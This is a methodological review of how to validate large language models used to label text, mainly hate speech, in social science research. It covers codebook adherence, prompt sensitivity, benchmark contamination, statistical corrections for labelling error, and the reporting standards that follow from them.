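A model can produce plausible labels while ignoring the codebook. Halterman and Keith (2024) warn in *Codebook LLMs* that a model may instead rely on a label's everyday meaning, learned in training. In a codebook on political violence in Pakistan, for example, a "riot" is a clash between groups that don't belong to the state. A crowd that beats up police officers falls under "violent political demonstration", although most people would call it a riot. Halterman and Keith tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on three such codebooks,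 one of them with 142 labels, and found that the models had limited ability to follow the codebooks. Fine-tuning on human-labelled examples raised scores by up to 55%.

A model that follows the everyday meaning of a label instead of the codebook's definition can still score well, because the two usually agree. Suppose a platform adopts Meta's rule allowing "Immigrants are useless," and 30 of 1,000 test posts depend on that rule. A model that ignores the rule but labels the other posts correctly will be 97% accurate. Its confidence won't reveal the problem either, since Casanova and colleagues found that models given a wrong definition stay just as confident.

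Halterman and Keith recommend tests that change the input and need no human labels. A team that works on hate speech could run two:

- Replace the label names with codes such as L1 and L2 and keep the definitions. If many labels change, the model was relying on the names.
- Collect posts that depend on a single rule, such as insults aimed at a party's voters, and run them with the rule and with its opposite. If the labels stay the same, the model is ignoring the rule.

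Tai and Li ran the test with coded names on Llama 3.3, a newer model with 70 billion parameters. For the credit-claiming codebook, the scores barely changed. For the Pakistan codebook, F1 on the category "other" was higher with the real name than with a code, so the model got some help from the name.

### Errors that F1 does not explain

Every disagreement between a model and a reference label counts as an error in F1, whatever the cause. Tai and Li distinguish four causes, each with its own remedy. The examples in the table are invented.

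| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model misapplied a clear rule | The codebook exempts quotation, but the model flags a post that quotes a slur to condemn it | A better model or prompt, or fine-tuning |
| The reference label is wrong or inconsistent | Annotators gave opposite labels to two nearly identical posts | Recheck the reference labels |
| The codebook is unclear or contradicts itself | One rule bans animal comparisons and another allows mockery of politicians, but neither covers a politician drawn as a pig | Reword the rules |
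| The codebook leaves a question open | Nobody has decided whether voters count as a targeted group | Decide, then relabel the affected posts |

To find the cause, Tai and Li calculate precision and recall for each category, look for pairs of categories that the model confuses, and read five to ten texts from each pair. In the Pakistan codebook, they found that annotators had to code a body found with bullet wounds as an assassination under one clause, although the definition required deliberate targeting. The entry for "other" gave little guidance on when to use it. They rewrote both entries and tested the revised codebook on 1,045 new reports. F1 for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54, but the average over all twelve categories barely changed.

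They did not rewrite the rule for government attacks on civilians, another weak category. The model found only 46% of these attacks, but the reference labels were inconsistent, with nearly identical reports of soldiers destroying suspected militants' houses placed in different categories. Changing the rule to raise F1 would have fitted the codebook to those inconsistencies.

A codebook revision that helps one model can hurt another. When Tai and Li rewrote a credit-claiming entry to fix Gemma's errors, Gemma's F1 on that category rose by 0.044, but Llama's fell by 0.029. Llama's macro-F1 also fell, by 0.035. Tai and Li caution that a higher F1 after a revision shows only that the model reproduces the reference labels better. Testing whether the codebook itself has improved would require new human annotators to apply both versions.

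### Sensitivity to the prompt and the model

Researchers who mean the same thing will word a prompt differently, and the wording can change a model's accuracy. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning and had models use each one to sort 500 questions by the type of answer they called for, such as a person, a number or a place. Accuracy ranged from 55% to 81% across the prompts for GPT-4o mini and from 39% to 76% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The models' answers varied much less when they judged how true political claims were.

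Both models are small and old. The best and worst prompts also listed the categories without defining them, so the results depended more on wording than they would have with a full codebook. Liu's remedy is to run several prompts and take the majority label. Using ten prompts raised accuracy by about 9% and made the results vary far less, but took ten times as many model calls. Some of the added consistency probably arises only because groups of ten drawn from the same 20 prompts share many prompts.

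McLaren and colleagues tested six open-weight models on four political science tasks, and a different model performed best on each. They also tried three popular ways of improving a prompt: adding labelled examples, telling the model it is an expert, and asking it to reason step by step. The table gives some of the larger effects on F1. "Distance" means whether a speech makes the effects of climate change seem near or far away.

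| Change to the prompt | Model | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding examples | DeepSeek R1 | Distance | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Expert role | Llama 3.1 | Distance | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Llama 3.1 | Distance | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | Tone of economic news | 0.71 | 0.47 |

Averaged over all the models, the expert role and step-by-step reasoning had almost no effect. Some of the swings on distance may be noise, because only about 112 of the 1,037 sentences mentioned environmental effects, and two of the task's three questions apply only to those sentences.

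Nakamura and colleagues, by contrast, found that recent medium-sized and large models performed similarly and that assigning the model a role mattered little compared with giving it clear rules. The two studies are compatible, since Nakamura's team averaged over 14 tasks and used newer models. A researcher still can't know in advance which model or prompt will do best on a single task.

In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025), four models, some with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, labelled three hate speech datasets while role-playing 16 personality types. Both the model and the personality affected the labels. Under many of the personalities, most models disagreed with the reference labels on more than 70% of Davidson and colleagues' tweets. The advice to keep political personas out of moderation prompts therefore applies to personality types too.

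#### Moderation systems that disagree about the same sentences

Fasching and Lelkes show how much ready-made systems differ. They inserted the names of 125 groups into the same hateful templates, which gave 7,668 sentences per group, and had seven systems score each sentence from 0 to 1. The table shows the average scores from six of the systems for two of the groups.

| System | Sentences about "woke people" | Sentences about Christians |
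|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Perspective | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.42 | 0.81 |

OpenAI's service scored the same insults almost twice as high when they targeted a religion, while Mistral's made little distinction. Researchers openly disagree about whether politics is a protected trait, and each service treats it differently without the user choosing how. Mistral's service also scored positive sentences about Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them 0.03.

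The scores somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because the same score can mean different things in different systems. OpenAI's moderation service flags text from about 0.40 and Mistral's from about 0.63. Fasching and Lelkes also deliberately gave the general-purpose models no definition of hate speech, so a shared codebook would probably bring those models closer together, but it can't do so for a moderation service that accepts no codebook. The systems date from 2024, and the artificial sentences contain none of the coded language of real posts.

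### Contamination

Hate speech datasets are public, and developers train language models on enormous amounts of public text. A benchmark is contaminated if the model's training text included the benchmark's posts, and the problem is worse if it also included their labels. The model may then reproduce a memorised label for a post it would otherwise misclassify. Suppose a model labels 75% of new posts correctly, but has memorised 40% of a benchmark's posts and labels 98% of those correctly. Its benchmark accuracy will be 0.4 × 98% + 0.6 × 75%, or about 84%, which is nine percentage points higher than its accuracy on new posts.

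Halterman and Keith consider their three political datasets mostly safe from this problem. Nakamura and colleagues avoided most of it by writing new codebooks and new labels, so a model that had memorised the published labels would have gained little. Developers rarely publish their training text, so for a well-known benchmark outsiders usually have to look for indirect signs:

- Give the model the first half of a benchmark post and ask for the rest. An exact completion shows that the post was in the training text. A failed attempt proves nothing, because a model can remember a label without being able to recite the post.
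- Reword the posts without changing their meaning, and check a sample by hand. A large drop in accuracy suggests that the model had memorised the originals.
- Collect posts written after the model's training ended and have the same annotators label them under the same codebook.

The new posts may be harder, so the last test needs a comparison, such as an older fine-tuned classifier that trained on neither set. If the prompted model falls from 84% to 75% while the older classifier stays at about 72%, memorisation is the likely cause. If both fall by about the same amount, the new posts are probably harder.

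The safest test uses new posts labelled by the researcher's own team, as long as the team does not publish the labels and then reuse the posts to test a later model.

### When people and models disagree

Grimmer and Stewart's rule that researchers must check automated labels against human judgement dates from a time when human readers were plainly better, which is no longer always true. According to *AI and Research Methods*, human labels become a less secure standard as models match or beat people on some tasks, so construct validity and robustness matter more. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that annotation quality alone gives little reason to prefer careful human coders to recent models.

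Bisbee and Spirling (2025), in *What To Do When Your LLM is Not State of the Art*, still require a trusted sample but let either people or the newest model label it. Nakamura and colleagues cite Bisbee and Spirling's 2026 working paper, *What to do when humans are no longer the gold standard*, among works that question whether human labels are error-free.

Using a newer model as the standard is risky when related models make the same mistakes. In data that Bisbee and Spirling reanalysed, three versions of GPT each missed between 34% and 42% of the social media posts that people had labelled offensive. If a newer GPT missed many of the same posts, using its labels as the standard would make the older versions look more accurate than they are.

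When the model and human annotators disagree, which label to trust depends on what the label is meant to record. People's own answers are the standard for descriptive labels, the post's author is the standard for intended sarcasm, and the community's judgement is the standard for reclaimed slurs. If the label records whether a post breaks a written rule, neither the model nor the annotators should be assumed correct. Someone who knows the codebook should read the disputed posts without knowing which label came from the model.

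Reviewing only the posts on which the human and model labels disagree makes the model look more accurate than it is. Suppose the human labels are wrong on 40 of 1,000 posts and the model's on 60, and that both are wrong on the same 15. They disagree on 70 posts. Even if the reviewer labels all 70 correctly, the 15 shared errors remain in the reference labels, so the model appears to be wrong on only 45 posts and its measured accuracy is 95.5% instead of 94%. The reviewer should therefore also read a random sample of the posts on which the labels agree.

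### A validation procedure

The procedure below combines the recommendations of McLaren and colleagues, Nakamura and colleagues, and Tai and Li.

1. Pilot the codebook. At least two people independently label a random sample of perhaps 200 posts, plus some likely hateful ones if hate is rare. If they agree poorly, a model has no clear target to match.
2. Revise the codebook. Read the disagreements, sort them by cause, and rewrite only the rules that caused repeated trouble. Then run several models on new posts and have people read those on which the models disagree, since these are the most likely to expose remaining gaps.
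3. Compare models and prompts on a few hundred human-labelled posts. Begin with the plain codebook and the models the team can afford. Add examples if the scores are too low, and try other prompt styles last. Reword the best prompt several times to see how much the labels move.
4. Freeze everything. Record the model's exact version, any compression of its weights, the full prompt, the settings that control randomness, and the rules for unclear output and refusals.
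5. Check the frozen system on fresh posts that nobody used in the earlier steps. Draw them from the collection under study, include posts the model did not flag, and have people label them without seeing the model's answers. Report precision and recall, and check errors by group.
6. Repeat the check after any change to the model, the prompt or the source of the posts.

The chosen prompt needs to be tested on newly labeled posts because the best score among many prompts is partly luck. If 20 prompts each have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors, the best of them will typically score about 85% on a sample of 200 posts but about 80% on new ones. If the team changes the prompt after seeing the final score, the posts used for that score become development data, and the next check needs new ones.

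Commercial models can change without notice, as Perspective did. McLaren and colleagues used only open-weight models partly for this reason, since researchers can keep a copy. Teams that depend on a commercial model can set aside a fixed group of posts and rerun it regularly. If the old version flags 40 of 2,000 posts as hateful, and the new version drops 10 of those flags and adds 50, the two versions agree on 97% of the posts, but the measured share of hate doubles from 2% to 4%. People should read the 60 posts whose labels changed to see which version follows the codebook better, and the team should then relabel the whole collection with one version before comparing months.

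## How labelling errors change a study's conclusions

Labelling errors can distort the shares, trends and group differences that most studies publish, even when the classifier's overall score looks acceptable. *Two Wrongs, No Right* measured this distortion for three small open models on six tasks from TweetEval. In the hate speech test, 43% of the 500 tweets were hateful. In the abortion test, 67.5% of the 280 tweets opposed abortion. The table shows the results under the plainest prompt.

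| Model | Hateful tweets missed | Other tweets wrongly flagged | Share labelled hateful (true share 43%) | Share labelled against abortion (true share 67.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 32% | 24% | 43% | 28% |
| Mistral | 5% | 60% | 75% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7% | 53% | 71% | 44% |

Zephyr's total for hate speech is exactly right only because its errors cancelled out. It missed 68 of the 215 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 68 of the 285 others. A researcher who compared only the totals would not have noticed that about a third of the tweets Zephyr flagged were not hateful.

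All three models understated opposition to abortion by 24 to 40 percentage points, often by labelling opposing tweets "none". A study based on Zephyr's labels would have described a heavily one-sided collection of tweets as undecided. Mistral's figure for opposition also varied with the prompt, from 54% when the prompt asked for brief reasoning to 37% when it stressed safety and fairness. A researcher could defend either prompt, but both gave figures that were far too low.

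These models have 7 billion parameters each and date from 2023 and 2024, so their error rates are a poor guide to current models, but the same arithmetic applies to any classifier. Suppose Zephyr kept the same error rates on a collection in which 10% of posts are hateful. It would flag 68.4% of the hateful posts and 23.9% of the others, or 0.1 × 68.4% + 0.9 × 23.9% = 28% of the collection. If only 0.7% of the posts were hateful, as in the HateDay samples, it would still flag 24%, so a fourteenfold difference in hate speech would appear as a drop of only about four percentage points.

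### Correcting a share with known error rates

If the error rates are known, a researcher can work backwards from the flagged share. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction, which epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests. The flagged posts consist of hits and false alarms:

flagged share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

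Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

In the example, this is (28.35 − 23.9) ÷ (68.4 − 23.9) = 4.45 ÷ 44.5, or 10%, which is the right answer.

The correction works only if the formula uses the error rates for the collection being studied. Researchers often measure them on a benchmark instead, where they can differ. The next table keeps the true share at 10% and recall at 68.4%, but varies the false-positive rate on the new collection while the formula still uses 23.9%.

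| Actual false-positive rate | Flagged share | "Corrected" share |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 20.3% | −8% |
| 20% | 24.8% | 2% |
| 23.9% | 28.4% | 10% |
| 30% | 33.8% | 22% |

Each percentage point of error in the false-positive rate changes the result by about two points. A researcher who gets a negative share can tell that something is wrong, but 2% and 22% both look plausible.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that errors may also be more common on widely seen content. If so, error rates from a convenience sample of test posts would give the wrong correction for any measure that counts views.

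### Correcting with a random sample of expert labels

It is safer to have experts label texts from the collection being studied. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) call their version of this approach design-based supervised learning in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. In its simplest form, experts label a random sample, and the researcher adds the average difference between the expert and model labels (expert minus model) to the model's estimate for the whole collection.

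Suppose a collection has 50,000 posts, of which 10% are hateful, and Zephyr flags 28.4% of them. Experts label a random 500.

| Expert label | Flagged by Zephyr | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 34 | 16 | 50 |
| Not hateful | 108 | 342 | 450 |
| Total | 142 | 358 | 500 |

In the sample, the experts' share is 10.0% and Zephyr's is 28.4%, which is 18.4 points higher. Subtracting that gap from Zephyr's share for the whole collection, also 28.4%, gives a corrected share of 10.0%. The correction doesn't use error rates from other data, so a domain shift between a benchmark and this collection can't bias it.

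Even without Zephyr, the experts' 500 labels give an estimate that 10% of posts are hateful. Adding the model's labels is meant to make this estimate more precise, but a poor model can make it less precise. Zephyr mislabels 124 of the 500 posts, so the gap between its labels and the experts' varies more from sample to sample than the share of hateful posts does. The 95% margin of error is about 4 points for the corrected estimate and 2.6 points for the expert labels alone.

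Later versions weight the model's labels by how useful they are. In *PPI++* (2023), a weight of 0 ignores the model and a weight of 1 applies the full correction. The best weight for Zephyr here is about 0.2. The table compares Zephyr's margins of error with those of the first section's classifier, which has 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate.

| Estimate from 500 expert labels | With Zephyr | With the better classifier |
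|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 2.6 points | 2.6 points |
| Full correction | 4.0 points | 2.2 points |
| Weighted correction | 2.5 points | 1.9 points |

With the better classifier, 500 expert labels are worth about 930. With Zephyr, they are worth about 550, which may not justify the trouble.

The weight also comes from the expert labels, so it is unreliable when there are few of them. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed when weighting beats using the expert labels alone. For normally distributed data, the correlation between model and expert labels must exceed 1 ÷ √(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of expert labels. This threshold is about 0.10 for 100 labels and 0.24 for 20. Zephyr's correlation in the example is about 0.30, enough to help a little. Mani, Xu and colleagues also found that using the same labels to choose the weight and calculate the estimate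 tends to make the confidence interval too narrow. Researchers can avoid this by splitting the labels in half, choosing the weight on one half and calculating the estimate on the other, then swapping the halves.

The full method of Egami and colleagues deals with a poor model by adding a step. A second, fitted model predicts the expert label from the language model's label and any other information about the post. In the example, 34 of the 142 flagged posts are hateful, so a flag counts as 0.24 instead of 1. Of the unflagged posts, 16 of 358 are hateful, so the absence of a flag counts as 0.04 instead of 0. The difference between them is 0.2, so this step does the same job as the weight. The researcher then corrects the predictions with the expert labels:

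corrected value = prediction + (expert label − prediction) ÷ probability of selection

The second term applies only to posts in the expert sample. Each post had a 1 in 100 chance of selection, so a flagged post that the experts called hateful gets a corrected value of 0.24 + 0.76 × 100, or about 76. The average over the collection is right, even though a value of 76 makes no sense for a single post. The researcher can also use the corrected values as the outcome in a regression, for example to test whether hate speech varies with the author's party.

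Egami and colleagues tested the method on existing datasets with 100 expert labels each. The table shows the typical error in the estimated share of a category, in percentage points.

| Task | Model's accuracy | Model alone | Expert labels alone | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 57% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Hate speech, six categories | 36% | 10.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

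The correction removes nearly all of the model's bias, but it improves on the expert labels only modestly. On emotion, the uncorrected model was the most accurate, but its 95% confidence intervals contained the true share only 67% of the time. On misinformation, they did so less than 1% of the time, although the model labelled 78% of the texts correctly. The corrected intervals contained the true share about 95% of the time on all four tasks.

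The method requires every document to have a known, nonzero chance of selection, so sampling by classifier score is also possible. It doesn't work if the documents of interest aren't available when the experts label, and it assumes the expert labels are correct.

*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) relaxes the last requirement. Two ordinary annotators label the random sample, and an expert rechecks part of it. The expert's labels correct the annotators', which correct the model's. In the paper's experiments, this cut the typical error by 10–17% compared with using only the expert's labels, provided the annotators' labels carried useful information. The expert must also recheck some posts on which the annotators agreed.

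### False differences between parties and periods

If a classifier has the same recall and false-positive rate for two groups, its errors shrink the difference between them but don't change its direction. Suppose 10% of one party's posts and 5% of another's are hateful. A classifier with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate flags 12.5% of the first party's posts and 8.75% of the second's, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to 3.75. The true gap is multiplied by recall minus the false-positive rate, here 0.75.

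Labelling errors that differ between groups can make a study find a difference where none exists. In the next example, the classifier wrongly flags more of Party B's ordinary posts, perhaps because Party B's supporters swear more.

| | Truly hateful | Recall | False-positive rate | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A's supporters | 5% | 80% | 2% | 5.9% |
| Party B's supporters | 5% | 80% | 6% | 9.7% |

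The classifier labels 95% of the posts correctly, yet Party B's supporters appear to write far more hate speech. Collecting more posts makes this worse, because it narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number. With 10,000 posts from each side, the false difference is about ten times its standard error.

Correcting both parties' figures with one pooled false-positive rate of 4% widens the gap between them, putting the estimated share of hateful posts at 2.5% for Party A and 7.5% for Party B. Using each party's own rates gives 5% for both. Researchers therefore need expert labels from every group they compare. If 10% of posts in each of two groups are hateful, 500 random labels per group give a margin of error of about 3.7 percentage points for the difference.

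Correcting two conditions separately for labelling errors can leave the difference between them too uncertain to interpret. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), on evaluating interactive language models, made separate corrections and included the uncertainty in the error rates in its result. The interval for the difference ran from −15 to +20 points, too wide to support any claim about its direction. The calculation allowed for misses even where the test sample contained none.

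Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 patients to see how errors distort a regression. The outcome was a side effect of a new drug, mentioned in the patients' notes, and the drug's true regression coefficient was 1.0.

| Simulated annotator | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects among treated patients, 1% among others | 94% | 0.37 |
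| Misses 3% of side effects among treated patients, 30% among others | 94% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator came closest to the truth. The other two were equally accurate, but their errors biased the estimate in opposite directions.

Yang and Wang also reran published studies with labels from different language models. One study had found that Russian state television credits the country's officials with good economic news. Labels from some models reproduced this result, while labels from others suggested that officials were more likely to be blamed for bad news. In a trial of a literacy programme, scores from eight models all showed a benefit, but its size ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 using human graders' scores. The model whose scores correlated best with the graders' gave a fairly low estimate.

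Labelling errors can also differ between periods. A team that labelled one year's tweets with Zephyr and the next year's with Mistral could report a rise in hate speech from 43% to 75% even if the actual rate had not changed.

A comparison group can help rule out some labelling errors as the cause of a result. Zu compared political conversations with chatbots before and after the Associated Press called the 2024 US presidential election. American users expressed more opinions afterwards, while users elsewhere showed no comparable shift. If the classifier's errors had changed everywhere at once, both groups would have shifted. The comparison can't rule out errors that changed only in American conversations, for example because the classifier handled messages about the winner differently. Checking a sample of labels from before and after the call in both groups would test for that.

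### How often model labels lead to wrong conclusions

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors overturn a result. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, including stance, ideology and hate speech, and had 18 models label the texts with several prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether two groups of texts differ in how often a label applies. One such hypothesis might be that Conservative manifestos in Britain take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one the human labels supported.

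Labels from the best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and labels from the smallest models about 50%. Each figure is the average of the false positive rate and the rate at which real differences were missed or reversed. With GPT-4o, 26% of the comparisons that showed no significant difference in the human labels showed one in the model's labels. Of the significant differences in the human labels, 32% disappeared and 4% reversed direction. Labels assigned at random gave an average of 53%.

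The 31% includes some borderline cases. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, this counts as an error, although the two results hardly differ. Baumann and colleagues found the estimates largely stable when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results. The models are also older than today's, but size alone brought diminishing returns. Moving from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters in the Llama family lowered the rate only from 37% to 32%.

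A regression compared possible predictors of a wrong conclusion. The table shows each predictor's share of the variation that the regression explained.

| Predictor | Share |
|---|---|
| Whether there was a significant difference to find | 57% |
| The task | 21% |
| Distance of the result from the significance threshold | 10% |
| The model's F1 on the task | 8% |
| The choice of model | 3% |
| Adding examples to the prompt, or more detail | about 0.1% |

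Together, the predictors explained only 15% of the variation, too little to identify which particular results are wrong. The clearest warning sign was a p-value near 0.05, where error rates approached 70%. A high F1 offered limited protection, and on one task a model with an F1 of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Agreement between human annotators did not predict the risk.

The researchers found a false difference about 10% of the time when they used only 100 randomly chosen human labels, and 30–38% of the time when they added the model's uncorrected labels for the remaining texts. But a small sample also misses real differences. With 50 texts from each group, a test would detect a difference between rates of 30% and 40% less than one time in five.

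Design-based supervised learning and a related method reduced false findings to about the level found with human labels alone. However, they missed real effects more often than mixing in uncorrected labels did, by up to 60 percentage points. This is because the corrections widen the confidence intervals to a realistic size, so small effects stop being significant, and not because they destroy information in the uncorrected labels.

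Wrong conclusions fell to about 20% with 1,000 human labels and no model, which was better on average than any method that used model labels. The test favours human labels somewhat, because the conclusions that counted as correct came from the same labels, and 1,000 of them could make up as much as 70% of a dataset. Still, a team that can afford 1,000 expert labels should analyse those alone first. Model labels are most useful when the effect is small, the collection is large and the model is accurate.

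The study also shows how easily a researcher could cheat by choosing the model and prompt that give the desired result. For 94% of the comparisons with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 68% of the real differences, some combination produced a significant effect in the opposite direction. A reader who sees only the chosen combination cannot detect this.

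### Texts with no single right label

All these corrections assume that every text has a correct label and that the experts know it. Nakamura and colleagues propose a method for texts on which careful readers can defend different labels even after the codebook has been revised. The researcher calculates the result twice, first counting every ambiguous text as outside the category and then counting every one as inside it. If the other labels are right, the true figure lies between the two results.

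Suppose experts read 200 posts from each of two parties.

| | Clearly hateful | Ambiguous | Clearly not hateful | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 30 | 20 | 150 | 15% | 25% |
| Party B | 36 | 6 | 158 | 18% | 21% |

Party A's share could be 6 points lower than Party B's or 7 points higher, depending on how annotators label the ambiguous posts. Settling those labels by majority vote would produce a single figure for each party and hide this range.

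People can't read every post in a large collection to find the ambiguous ones, so Nakamura and colleagues have several models label all the posts and treat disagreement among them as a sign of ambiguity. People then review a random sample, and the researchers use the difference between the reviewers' judgements and the models' to correct the estimate for the whole collection, as in design-based supervised learning. For example, if the models disagree on 17% of the sample but reviewers find only 12% of it ambiguous, the models' estimate is 5 percentage points too high in the sample. If the models disagree on 15% of all posts, the corrected share is therefore 10%.

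One study examined which countries describe climate change as a security threat in United Nations speeches. Its definition combined the language of existential threat with a role for the Security Council, so a speech that called climate change a "grave threat to humankind's survival" but did not mention the Council was hard to label. Reviewers found 24 of 200 passages ambiguous. An estimated effect could change sign depending on how a researcher labels such passages, but a regression on uncorrected model labels and design-based supervised learning both gave estimates that looked much more precise.

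The bounds describe extreme cases. In the example, Party A's share exceeds Party B's by 7 points only if all of A's ambiguous posts are hateful and none of B's are, which is unlikely if one reader applies the same standard to both. A difference can therefore still be plausible when the bounds include zero, but it depends on judgement calls. If many texts are ambiguous, the bounds become too wide to be useful, and a clearer codebook is the better remedy. Reviewers should mark a text as ambiguous when in doubt, because missing ambiguous texts makes the bounds too narrow.

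### What a paper should report

Validation is still uneven. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on language models as annotators. Of the 85 that recommended the practice, 48 disregarded validation. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) adds that older versions of commercial models can disappear, so a paper may be the only record of how its labels came about. Combining the advice in these works, a paper that relies on automated labels should report:

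- the codebook, the full prompt, the exact model version and the dates on which it ran;
- every combination of model and prompt that the team tried, how it chose among them, and the main result under each;
- how many texts people labelled, who labelled them, and each text's chance of selection;
- recall and the false-positive rate, with the counts behind them, for every group or period that the paper compares;
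- the main result with and without correction, each with a confidence interval;
- the share of ambiguous texts, and whether the conclusion holds at both ends of the bounds;
- the human and model labels and the analysis code, where privacy and platform rules allow.

Teams should choose the model, prompt and hypotheses before they see the results, and register those choices publicly. If they run several combinations, they should register them all and report every result.

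A paper could report the central figures for the invented collection of 50,000 posts in a few lines: "The model flagged 28.4% of posts. Two experts labelled a random sample of 500. The model found 34 of the 50 hateful posts (68%) and wrongly flagged 108 of the other 450 (24%). After correcting for these errors, we estimate that 10.0% of posts are hateful, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. The expert labels alone give the same estimate, with a margin of 2.6 points." A reader could then see that adding the model to the expert labels narrowed the margin of error by only 0.1 points.
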